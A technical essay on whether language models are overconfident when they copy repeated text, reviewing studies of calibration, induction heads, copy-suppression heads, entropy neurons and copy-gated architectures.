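A score near zero suggests that a mutation is harmless, and a strongly negative score suggests that it is damaging. If the original residue has a probability of 0.3 and the mutant 0.1, the score is −1.1. If the original has a probability of 0.9999 and the other 19 amino acids share the remainder equally, every mutation at that position scores about −12. A model can assign such probabilities throughout a repeated domain, which makes nearly every mutation look damaging, including those that a laboratory test would find harmless. These mutations score badly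 because they break the match with the other copy, and that match may have little to do with the protein's function.

The likelihood of a whole sequence can mislead in the same way. If a designer ranks candidate proteins by likelihood, a duplicated segment raises a protein's score. A random string followed by a copy of itself can outrank a working protein, even though it would probably not fold into anything useful.

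Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found the same problem, although they did not set out to study repeats. They compared models' scores with the results of 154 laboratory experiments on mutations. Agreement was best when the average loss on the original sequence was about 1.2 nats per residue, or a typical probability of 0.3, and it declined at higher or lower losses. For the human protein PTEN, the largest ESM2 model, with 15 billion parameters, gave almost every residue a probability near 1, and the correlation between its scores and the measured effects was below 0.3. A version with 150 million parameters reached correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for protein stability.

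Scores became worse at comparing positions when the model was highly confident. A useful score has to separate positions where almost any change does damage from those that tolerate change, and a model that is nearly certain everywhere can't do this. But the ranking of different mutations at a single position improved as the predicted probability rose. Hou and colleagues traced the high probabilities to model size, training data and chance differences between training runs. A repeat in the input can also produce probabilities this high.

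One remedy is to mask both copies of the residue. In *A paired sequence language model for protein-protein interaction modeling*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested ESM2 on pairs of interacting proteins, including about a thousand pairs of identical proteins. They masked the same positions in both copies "to avoid trivial inference". ESM2's average perplexity on the identical pairs was 8.40, far above the value of about 1 that doubling can produce. The two studies used different proteins, so the gap isn't an exact measure of copying, but it gives an idea of how much of the model's uncertainty a lookup can hide.

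ESM2 may still be well calibrated on a doubled sequence, where copying is right, but it is a mistake to read its probabilities as a measure of fitness. Similarly, low perplexity is not a reliable sign of good writing, because a page that repeats one paragraph ten times would also have very low perplexity. The protein results suggest a way to test whether text models copy too confidently, and they show that copying can override a model's other knowledge. They can't settle whether text models are overconfident, because a text model has a vocabulary thousands of times larger, usually predicts in one direction only, and learned from documents with their own rates of copying and change.

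### Altered repeats in text

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) builds an altered-repeat test from simple facts. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "Google", the altered token, and "Apple", the true one. GPT-2 Small gave a higher probability to the altered token in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

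The researchers intended to use only facts that the model completes correctly on its own, because otherwise the copy has no knowledge to override. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met this condition. They rebuilt the data set with 6,098 prompts that did, keeping only those where the model's top prediction was either the true or the altered token. GPT-2 still followed the altered copy 5,794 times and gave the true answer only 304 times, or 5%.

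The word "Redefine" could be read as asking the model to accept the new claim, which would make "Google" the right answer. Dotsinski and colleagues also tried other opening words. "Fact Check", which should invite doubt, lowered the share of true answers to 3.4%, and "Review" lowered it to 1.9%. The highest share was 6.4%, with "Assess". If GPT-2 were following an instruction, the choice of word should have made more difference.

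Rewording the second sentence had a much larger effect. When it became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8% of 4,329 prompts. The false claim was still in the input, but the words leading up to the answer no longer matched it. Some of the prompts were new, so the two percentages don't cover identical facts, but a change from 5% to half is too large to dismiss for that reason. GPT-2's preference for the false answer seems to depend much more on the verbatim repeat than on the claim itself.

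Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, gave the true answer to 15% of the repeated-sentence prompts, three times GPT-2's share, but it still copied most of the time. Both are base models, and Dotsinski and colleagues warn against extending the results to chat assistants.

These experiments have two gaps as evidence of overconfidence. They record which token ranked higher but not how probable it was, so a model that gave "Google" a probability of 0.4 and "Apple" 0.3 counts the same as one that gave "Google" 0.999. They also provide no frequency to compare with the model's probability. The prompt stops before the answer, and nobody knows how often a document that has just attributed the iPhone to Google would do so again in the same words. It may well do so most of the time, since writers seldom contradict themselves within two sentences.

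An experimenter can set the frequency of changes by duplicating many random sequences and replacing 10% of the tokens in each second copy at random. Once enough of the copy has appeared to show the rate of replacement, a calibrated model should give the original token a probability of about 0.9. If it averages 0.99, it is overconfident by nine percentage points. Repeating the experiment with 1% and 30% of tokens replaced would show whether the model adjusts its confidence to the rate or is equally confident on anything that looks like a copy. Wen and colleagues ran similar tests with randomly flipped tokens, but they scored finished outputs rather than probabilities.

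Even this test would measure adaptation to an artificial kind of text. A model calibrated on human documents might predict changes in names and dates but never in a random "the", so it could fail the test while being well calibrated on real near-duplicates. The evaluation would also need real near-duplicates, such as form letters or successive versions of a web page.

### When the prompt states the odds

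Some prompts give enough information to calculate the right probability for the next word. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, from which someone draws one without looking. The probability that the next word is "red" should be 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. If the remaining 0.3% went to "blue", GPT-4o's expected loss on such a draw would be about 2.9 nats, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50% for each color.

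The researchers tested 12 models on bags of marbles, short word problems and draws from a range of numbers. On the marbles and word problems, always giving 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any chat-tuned model did. Several models also showed biases unrelated to the numbers. GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever option the prompt mentioned first, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second.

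Tuning for chat made the models more certain. For the eight models with both a base and a chat version, the chat version's predictions had much lower entropy than the base version's, on average about half the entropy of the stated odds. Calibration is harder to compare directly because, on the marble problems, the base models gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours and spread the rest over other ways to continue the sentence.

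This is much clearer evidence of overconfidence than the altered-repeat tests, because we can compare the model's probability with a definite number. It still assumes, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, that the next word should follow the odds described in the story. Someone inventing such a story might write "red" more than half of the time because there are more red marbles. But it is hard to believe that writers would do so 997 times in 1,000 when there is only one more red marble.

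The finding can't be applied to repeated text, because the model couldn't tell which colour to choose by copying. Both colours appear in the prompt, and no earlier passage shows how the draw ended. The finding does show that a capable chat model of 2024 could be almost certain when its input implied an even split. A model with that tendency might also be too sure of a copied word when the input shows that copies often vary, but someone would have to test this directly.

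### The missing reliability diagram

A reliability diagram with one curve for copied positions and another for the rest would be the natural way to settle the matter for ordinary text, but no one appears to have published one for a text model. Recent diagrams divide predictions in other ways. Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, plot the accuracy of whole answers against the model's confidence in their meaning.

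*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) reports the nearest thing to such a split. In one band of low-loss tokens in natural text, 61% completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context, compared with 11.2% elsewhere. So repeated pairs are heavily concentrated among the tokens that the model predicts well. But the comparison can't show how many copied predictions were confident and wrong, because those have a high loss and fall outside the band.

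In their simplified model of a network's output layer, storing a distribution split evenly over k tokens takes about k times as much capacity as storing one with a single possible continuation. This suggests that a passage that always continues the same way should be easy to learn accurately, and that errors are more likely where a copy may or may not depart from its source, such as at the city name in a reused advertisement.

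The missing diagram should separate copied text from other text using only what comes before the prediction, for example whether the last five tokens match an earlier passage. The copied group then includes the positions where the match ends, which are where overconfidence can show up. Defining "copied" as completing a pair seen earlier would leave those positions out. Like the count of repeated pairs in the Pile, it would include only the cases where copying succeeds, so the model would look underconfident no matter how often it copied wrongly.

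The confidence scale also needs care, because ten equal bins would group predictions made at 0.91 with those made at 0.9999. Nakkiran and colleagues smooth their curves with a bandwidth of 0.05, which is reasonable for whole answers but would blur the differences near 1 that matter most for copied text. Bins with edges at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 would keep these predictions apart, but they would need a much larger sample. At a confidence of 0.999, a calibrated model would be expected to make only ten errors in 10,000 copied positions.

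## How attention heads that copy produce near-certain predictions

A transformer's probability for a copied token depends on many components that add to the same logits. Induction heads are the best understood of these components.

### The induction circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head promotes "sat" as the next token. At each position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token at that position. Attention heads read these vectors and add their results to them. Copying "sat" takes two heads in different layers:

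1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token into the next. The vector at the first "sat" now also carries a mark for "cat", the token before it.
2. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token, the second "cat", with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at the first "sat" matches, so the head puts most of its attention weight there.
3. The induction head reads "sat" from that position and adds a vector at the current position that raises the logit of "sat".

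When the second "sat" appears, it matches the mark at "on", and the induction head can keep copying to the end of the sentence. The circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random tokens. If the current token is new, the head typically attends to the first position in the input and adds almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because the marks must be in place before the induction head can use them. A model with only one attention layer copies more crudely, by raising the probability of any earlier token that could plausibly come next. An induction head singles out the token that followed the current one last time, which can justify much more confidence.

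How much one match raises the chance of another depends on the text. The simplest version of the circuit matches a single token, and in the worked example with q = 0.1, one match raised the chance of another only to 0.11. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) calls the success rate of such one-token matches their reliability. A model that used only these matches would be calibrated if its confidence in the copied token equalled this rate. Reaching 0.99 on ordinary text requires longer matches, and some induction heads use marks from further back than the previous token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

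The amount a single head can add to a logit is limited because its attention weights sum to 1. Suppose an input has 100 positions, and the one matching position has an attention score 5 higher than each of the others. After softmax, it gets 60% of the weight. If the head would add 10 to the logit at full weight, it now adds 6. With two matches that have the same continuation, their combined weight is 75% and the head adds 7.5. With ten such matches, it adds 9.4. Each further copy therefore increases the model's confidence less, at least through this head.

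If the two matches have different continuations, the head may split its weight between them and add about 3.8 to each. This is common. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that words like "the" and "New" often have several different successors within one text.

### From logits to near certainty

The copied token's logit has to be large for the prediction to be near-certain, because it competes with every other token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the copied token has logit z, and every other logit is zero, the copied token's probability is e^z / (e^z + 49,999).

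| Logit of the copied token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 |
| 10.8 | 0.5 |
| 13.0 | 0.9 |
| 15.4 | 0.99 |
| 17.7 | 0.999 |
| 20.0 | 0.9999 |

If the other 49,999 tokens all have a logit of 0, the copied token needs a logit of 10.8 to match their combined probability. Each additional 2.3 multiplies its odds by ten, so it reaches a probability of 0.99 at 15.4. In real text, some other tokens are plausible too, so the copied token needs a higher logit. If one rival has a logit of 12, the copied token needs 16.9 to reach 0.99.

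In the worked example, each matching token multiplied the odds of a copy by ten. A calibrated network would therefore have to raise the copied token's logit by very roughly 2.3 for each match, and stop at the limit set by how often copies differ from their source.

Several attention heads could make a model overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a token starts at even odds and one match justifies odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. If four heads detect that match and each adds 2.3 to the token's log-odds, the odds become 10,000 to 1 and the probability 0.9999. This argument is theoretical, and training could prevent the error because it adjusts all the heads together. If the same four heads always responded at once, each would end up adding about 0.6 and the total would be right. Other components, such as copy-suppression heads and entropy neurons, can also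 lower the model's confidence.

Double counting is more plausible where heads respond together much more strongly than they do on typical training text, as may happen on exact repeats. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head's behaviour in a particular context departs from its average. On natural text, the induction heads were in the bottom third of the network by this measure. On repeated text, four of them, in three different layers, showed the largest increases of any head. Double counting could do harm on a near-duplicate that activates the same heads, though it would do none on an exact repeat.

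### How far ahead the copied token is

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave long documents to Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, and told it to reproduce a particular passage exactly. At each step they calculated a margin, the logit of the next token in the source minus the highest logit of any other token. With a margin of 4.6, the source token is about 100 times as probable as the most probable alternative.

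Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while most errors had margins close to zero. When the model changed a token in the middle of a passage, the correct token was usually only slightly behind the one it chose. In one such case, it was copying a random key and wrote a lower-case "p" instead of a capital. When the model failed to stop at the end of a passage, the next source token was usually only slightly ahead of the alternative.

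When Qwen3-8B copied wrongly, its top two tokens were typically almost tied, so neither could have a probability much above 0.5. This is evidence against overconfidence in this setting. Wen and colleagues' copying tests had left the question open. Zhang and colleagues don't give a reliability diagram, though. They describe where most errors fall, and a few confident errors would be enough to make predictions at 0.999 overconfident. They use "calibrate" to mean applying a learned correction to the margins, not comparing probabilities with frequencies. With this correction, their copying method raised the share of passages that Qwen3-8B reproduced perfectly from 60% to 77%. Without it, the share stayed at 60%, as one would expect if most of the errors were near-ties.

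A model can be very confident in each token and still fail to reproduce a whole passage. Qwen3-8B copied 67% of the random keys without a mistake. If a key had 200 tokens and each had an independent 0.998 chance of being right, the whole key would come out right 67% of the time. In that case, 99.8% confidence in each token would be well calibrated.

### Taking the heads away

Olsson and colleagues examined how much real models depend on this circuit by studying 34 transformers and removing individual heads more than 50,000 times. They found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They judged their evidence that induction heads cause this improvement to be causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

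Ablations in newer models support a causal role for induction heads in copying patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tests this by setting the output of every induction head to zero. On artificial sequences whose patterns the models had to learn from the input, accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

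Şahin and colleagues intervened in training instead. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the Pile. The ordinary model was trained to predict every token. For the other, HAPAX, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that complete a repeated pair. These tokens remained in the context, but HAPAX was not trained to predict them. They then gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The accuracy of a stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens, was 89% lower.

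HAPAX's loss excludes positions where the correct token would complete a repeated pair, so at the remaining positions a token that followed the current one earlier is never correct. The best predictor for this loss would therefore lower the probability of earlier continuations. Şahin and colleagues found signs that HAPAX had learned to do so. Its accuracy on repeated natural text rose at first and then declined during training. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the earlier continuation, six lowered its probability. How strongly a model copies, and even whether its heads raise or lower the probability of earlier continuations, seems to depend on how often copying gave the right answer in training. This is some reason to expect an ordinary model to copy about as strongly as it should on text that resembles its training data, although heavy duplication in that data can damage induction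 heads.

HAPAX didn't completely lose the ability to copy. One reason may be that a weak induction pattern appears almost by itself. When Şahin and colleagues took the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads and inserted it into an untrained network, some later heads immediately attended more to the token that should come next. The highest average attention to that token rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

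The reduced copying left many other abilities unharmed. The researchers gave both models five worked examples and then a question that called for a new answer, such as a country's capital or the translation of a word. The models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount on 21 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. It did much worse on some others, such as sentiment classification, where it scored 16% and the ordinary model scored 64%.

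That gap reflected copying more than an understanding of sentiment. The task has few possible labels, so the right one often appears in the examples. When the researchers used only examples with other labels, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 3%, while HAPAX scored 35%. The ordinary model had apparently been copying labels from the examples, and it probably kept doing so when they were all wrong. As with the altered facts about the iPhone, copying seems to have overridden other information, but the test doesn't show how confident the model was.

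### Copying tokens and copying words

Language models can copy ordinary prose word by word or by meaning, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies different attention heads for each. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, like the head in the cat example. Concept induction heads copy whole words or names, even those made of several tokens.

To find concept heads, the researchers repeated a sequence of random tokens that ended with a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded each head's output just before the second "waxwing" and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different, so there was nothing to copy. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after the next one, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They identified token heads similarly, by checking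 whether the inserted output raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. The two kinds also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", the last piece.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head in turn and asked Llama-2-7b to copy or transform lists of ten words. Without token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. Removing concept heads made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

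Removing either kind of attention head did not stop the model from copying English words. So on ordinary prose both routes often support the same word, and each is strong enough to make it the top prediction. This overlap could lead to double counting, but Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether the combined confidence is too high.

Certainty about the exact wording seems to come mostly from token heads. When the researchers removed 32 of them from Llama-2-7b and had it copy a sentence, it kept the meaning but changed the word order and a preposition. Llama-3-8b, after the same treatment, rewrote a loop in a Python program as a single-line expression. A concept head can support both "sofa" and "couch", so a model that relied on such heads alone would have to split its probability between them.

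### A model with an explicit copy gate

In an ordinary transformer, no single number represents how much a prediction relies on copying. The copy-paste language models that Godey and Artzi introduced in October 2026 do have one. Next to the usual output layer, these models have a copy head that gives each earlier position a weight. Adding up the weights of positions that hold the same token yields a second distribution, p_copy, over the tokens in the input. A gate g mixes it with the usual distribution:

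p = (1 − g) p_LM + g p_copy

The gate is g = c(1 − s), where c is the probability that the usual output layer gives to a special copy marker, and s is the share of its weight that the copy head puts on a "sink", which means that no earlier token is suitable. The model learns when to open the gate from the ordinary prediction loss. Godey and Artzi don't label which tokens are copies.

The formula has the same form as the ideal predictor's, P × (1 − e) + (1 − P) × q, with g replacing P, the probability that the passage is a copy. Mixing also limits double counting. If both distributions give a token 0.9, so does the mixture, whatever the value of g. Two separate additions to a logit, each multiplying the odds by 9, would turn even odds into 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If the two sources were independent, 0.988 would be correct and the mixture would be underconfident.

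A gate is also limited because the copying part can only add probability to words from the context, as *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) notes of earlier designs of this type. It can't mark an earlier word as less likely than usual, which some heads in ordinary transformers do.

Godey and Artzi compared copy-paste and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token to be copied more than 30% of its attention on average. With 128 tokens in total, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads and the copy-paste models had 4, but the copy-paste models copied better. Copy-paste models with full attention predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models became worse as the distance between the copies grew. At 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with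 full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats per token, although the sequence was well within its training length.

No calibrated model could have a loss that high, because its average loss would equal its average entropy, which can't exceed 10.8 nats, the entropy of a uniform guess over the vocabulary's 49,152 tokens. The model had evidently lost track of the copy but still favoured some tokens over others, probably those common in ordinary text. Its predictions were too concentrated, but it didn't necessarily give any single wrong token a high probability.

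Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain from the copy head to its effect on training. An ordinary output layer passes only a compressed signal back to the rest of the network, and the copy head provides a second path. When they blocked this path in a model with 135 million parameters, only about a quarter of the improvement remained. The better copying therefore doesn't imply that ordinary models are miscalibrated on natural text.

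They also added a simple copy distribution, with a fixed gate, to ordinary models that had already been trained. The best gate value was 0.002 or less. If the models had been generally underconfident about copying in web text, a larger gate should have helped, provided the added distribution pointed to the right tokens. The test can't detect overconfidence, because a gate can't be negative.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the learned gate is calibrated. Godey and Artzi grouped tokens by c and found that the copy-paste models had a lower loss than the ordinary ones in every group, but they didn't compare the gate with how often copying was right. A low gate on a copied token isn't necessarily a mistake, because the usual output layer still copies some tokens with the help of the remaining induction heads. In the 135-million-parameter model, g averaged only 0.09, far below the share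 of positions that complete a repeated pair in the Pile. A fairer test than checking the gate alone would select positions where the copy head puts nearly all its weight on one token, then compare that token's final probability with how often it actually comes next.

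## The parts of the network that lower confidence in copying

If several attention heads each raise the logit of the same copied token, the total can exceed what the evidence justifies. Other parts of the network counteract this. Some attention heads lower the logit of a particular copied token, and some neurons in the last layer make the whole prediction less certain. The most detailed studies of both use GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, so most of the numbers below come from that model.

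### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, took apart a single attention head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love". An induction head looks for earlier copies of the current token, whereas this head looks for earlier copies of the token that the network is about to predict.
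3. L10H7 adds a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so "war" can win.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without the head, GPT-2 Small continues with "love and love". Ordinary web text contains many similar cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely. It also suppresses close variants, so an earlier "prisons" can lower the logit of "prison".

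For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, L10H7's weights put the attended token among the ten that the head suppresses most. Most of the exceptions listed are function words such as "of" and "the".

To measure how much of L10H7's work is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept only what it fetched from earlier positions holding the 5% of tokens that the network was predicting most strongly, and from that they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token at that position. On average, this changed the intact model's output probabilities 23.1% as much as removing the head's whole direct effect on the output did, so copy suppression accounts for the other 76.9%.

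The researchers know less about when the head acts. When they recomputed its attention using only the tokens being predicted, they recovered 25% of its effect. This rose to 61% when they also allowed for related words and fitted a correction for each token. The unexplained part matters for calibration, which depends on whether the head lowers a logit by the right amount at the right time.

L10H7 reduces the average loss, but it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Half of the benefit comes from the 5% of predictions where the head matters most. Hedging against wrong copies would produce a similar pattern, since it would raise the loss a little whenever the copy was right and lower it a lot when a confident copy was wrong.

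Copying is always right on an exact repeat, so lowering confidence in it never helps. Yet when McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowered the logit of the token that had followed last time more than any other head did.

Copy suppression also makes ablation experiments on copying heads harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a head that copies a name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, and the name's logit partly recovers. In one naming task, this effect explained 39% of the network's compensation for three missing copying heads. Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is missing, L11H10 in the next layer has more to suppress and does part of the suppression that L10H7 would have done. Removing one head at a time can therefore understate how much copying or suppression contributes.

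### Does the head reduce overconfidence?

Most attention heads lower the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions, but L10H7 and two other suppressing heads, L11H10 and L8H10, raise it. Higher entropy alone doesn't mean better calibration, so McDougall and colleagues also defined an overconfidence metric. They subtract the diagonal of a reliability diagram from the model's curve, which gives the model's calibration error at each level of confidence. They compare this error curve with that of an imaginary model that is always certain, using a normalised inner product. The metric is 1 if the model behaves like the imaginary one and 0 if it is perfectly calibrated. It can also be 0 if overconfidence at some levels cancels underconfidence at others.

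The paper's account of the result contradicts itself. Its text states that removing L10H7's direct effect pushes the model "from net overconfident to net under-confident", which would mean the head makes GPT-2 more overconfident. But the chart's caption states that L10H7 decreases overconfidence while most other heads increase it. The caption is more likely to be right, because removing the head lowers entropy, making predictions more confident, and raises the loss, so a large gain in accuracy is unlikely. The sentence in the text probably has the two directions reversed. It is therefore unclear whether the intact model is slightly overconfident or slightly underconfident by this metric, which covers text in general rather than repeated text.

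McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form, and call all three speculative. One is that they form because they reduce overconfidence. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats when the prediction is right, but raises it by 4.6 nats when the prediction is wrong, so training should favour a component that prevents overconfidence. The entropy and calibration results fit this theory but don't rule out the others.

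Another theory is that the heads correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers. Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them, as Church measured in news stories. Early layers may promote such words everywhere, even directly after "love and", and a later head then removes the promotion where it doesn't belong. This would explain why L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress function words. One use of "the" barely changes the chance that it will appear again, so promoting it in early layers would do little to improve predictions.

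The last theory is that suppressing heads counteract a side effect of GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so each token tends to predict itself as the next token. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

A result from a much smaller network suggests that suppression doesn't always lower confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 2.2 apart on average, one head learned to copy numbers from the list and the other to suppress them. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and the entropy, so the head had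 been making the model more confident.

A suppressing head can raise confidence in the right answer if it lowers the wrong candidates more than the right one. Suppose the copying head adds 10 to the right number's logit and 6 to a wrong one's. If the suppressing head then subtracts 1 and 3, the right number's lead grows from 4 to 6. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts copying in whichever direction is needed, down in GPT-2, where copying is often wrong, and up in their model, where it is nearly always right. The comparison is loose, because the two heads in their model are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head promotes.

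Whether a suppressing head formed at all depended on the training data. With an average gap of about 4.7, both heads copied instead, each handling different numbers. With similar average gaps but very little variation, one head almost switched off. This suggests that a suppressing head can arise because the task leaves a spare head with only small corrections to make.

### Entropy neurons

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a block of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the vector at the current position. Most neurons in the last layer change the output by raising some logits and lowering others. Entropy neurons have almost no direct effect on the logits but still change the model's confidence, through a mechanism that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

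The network rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks all of it more, including the part that determines the logits.

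Suppose an entropy neuron adds a component at right angles to the existing vector, with three quarters of its length. The vector becomes 25% longer, so normalisation shrinks the original part to 80% of its size. If a copied token has a logit of 15.4 and the 49,999 other tokens have logits of 0, the copied token's logit drops to 12.3 and its probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.82. It is still the top token, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

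A suppressing head can change which token ranks first. If the copied token has a logit of 15.4 and the correct one 14, subtracting 3 from the copied token's logit puts the correct token first. Shrinking both logits to 80% gives 12.3 and 11.2, so the model still predicts the wrong token, but less confidently.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting a neuron's activation to its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small it removed much of the effect of changing the activation. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

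*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested these neurons independently. Ablating the three strongest in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same ablation changed neither in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in layer 11, written 11.2378. On ordinary web text, it slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

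Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's overall frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are roughly what the model predicts when it has little other information. Unlike entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons can change which token ranks first.

### The neurons' response to repeated text

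To see what these neurons do during copying, Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens from C4, doubled each one and ran the results through GPT-2 Small. (Their appendix gives the number as 500.) Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, as usual, and four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially in activation. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation at its average in the first copy. Capping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy in the second copy by up to 70%.

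A 70% cut in entropy is a small change in probability here because the entropy was already low. If the model gives the copied token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary, the entropy is about 0.16 nats. Cutting that by 70% raises the token's probability to about 0.997. The neuron may therefore only be keeping the probability at 0.99 when it would otherwise rise to 0.997. This makes the model more underconfident on a doubled passage, and can only be useful where copies sometimes differ from their source.

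Neuron 11.2378 responds to induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the strongest induction head in GPT-2 Small by forcing it to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they also disabled two more induction heads, the activation fell close to its level in the first copy. In a separate test, they replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copies. This erased the information about which token to copy, but the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, which appears to reach it through other components in later layers.

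A neuron that responds to induction heads could offset double counting by scaling the prediction back down when those heads push a logit too high. We don't know whether it does so by the right amount. Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy, not accuracy, and acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence.

The effect was smaller on natural repeats. On 1,000 C4 texts in which a string of six tokens occurred twice, suppressing neuron 11.2378 lowered entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, raised entropy mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat. An ideal predictor would also be less confident when the match is that short, since a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well introduce someone else.

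Some confidence neurons raise the model's confidence in copying instead of lowering it. In Pythia 410M, several token-frequency neurons became more active on doubled text. Removing the extra activity of three of them raised entropy, so that activity had been making the model more confident. One of the three had the opposite effect on ordinary text, where it raised entropy, so a neuron's effect on ordinary text doesn't always predict its effect on repeated text.

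### Copying comes first in training

If suppression develops later than copying, a model should go through a period of copying too much during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such a period in the Pythia models. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A model passes the test if it gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

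Pythia 160M's accuracy began near chance, at 50%, fell to 31.7% by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and later recovered to near its maximum. The model was improving overall during the same period: its average loss on a sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also dropped below chance in all nine other training runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined at this size.

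The researchers traced the wrong preference to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the preference for the correct name. To confirm that the heads were copying, they changed the name the heads read at its first mention, and the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

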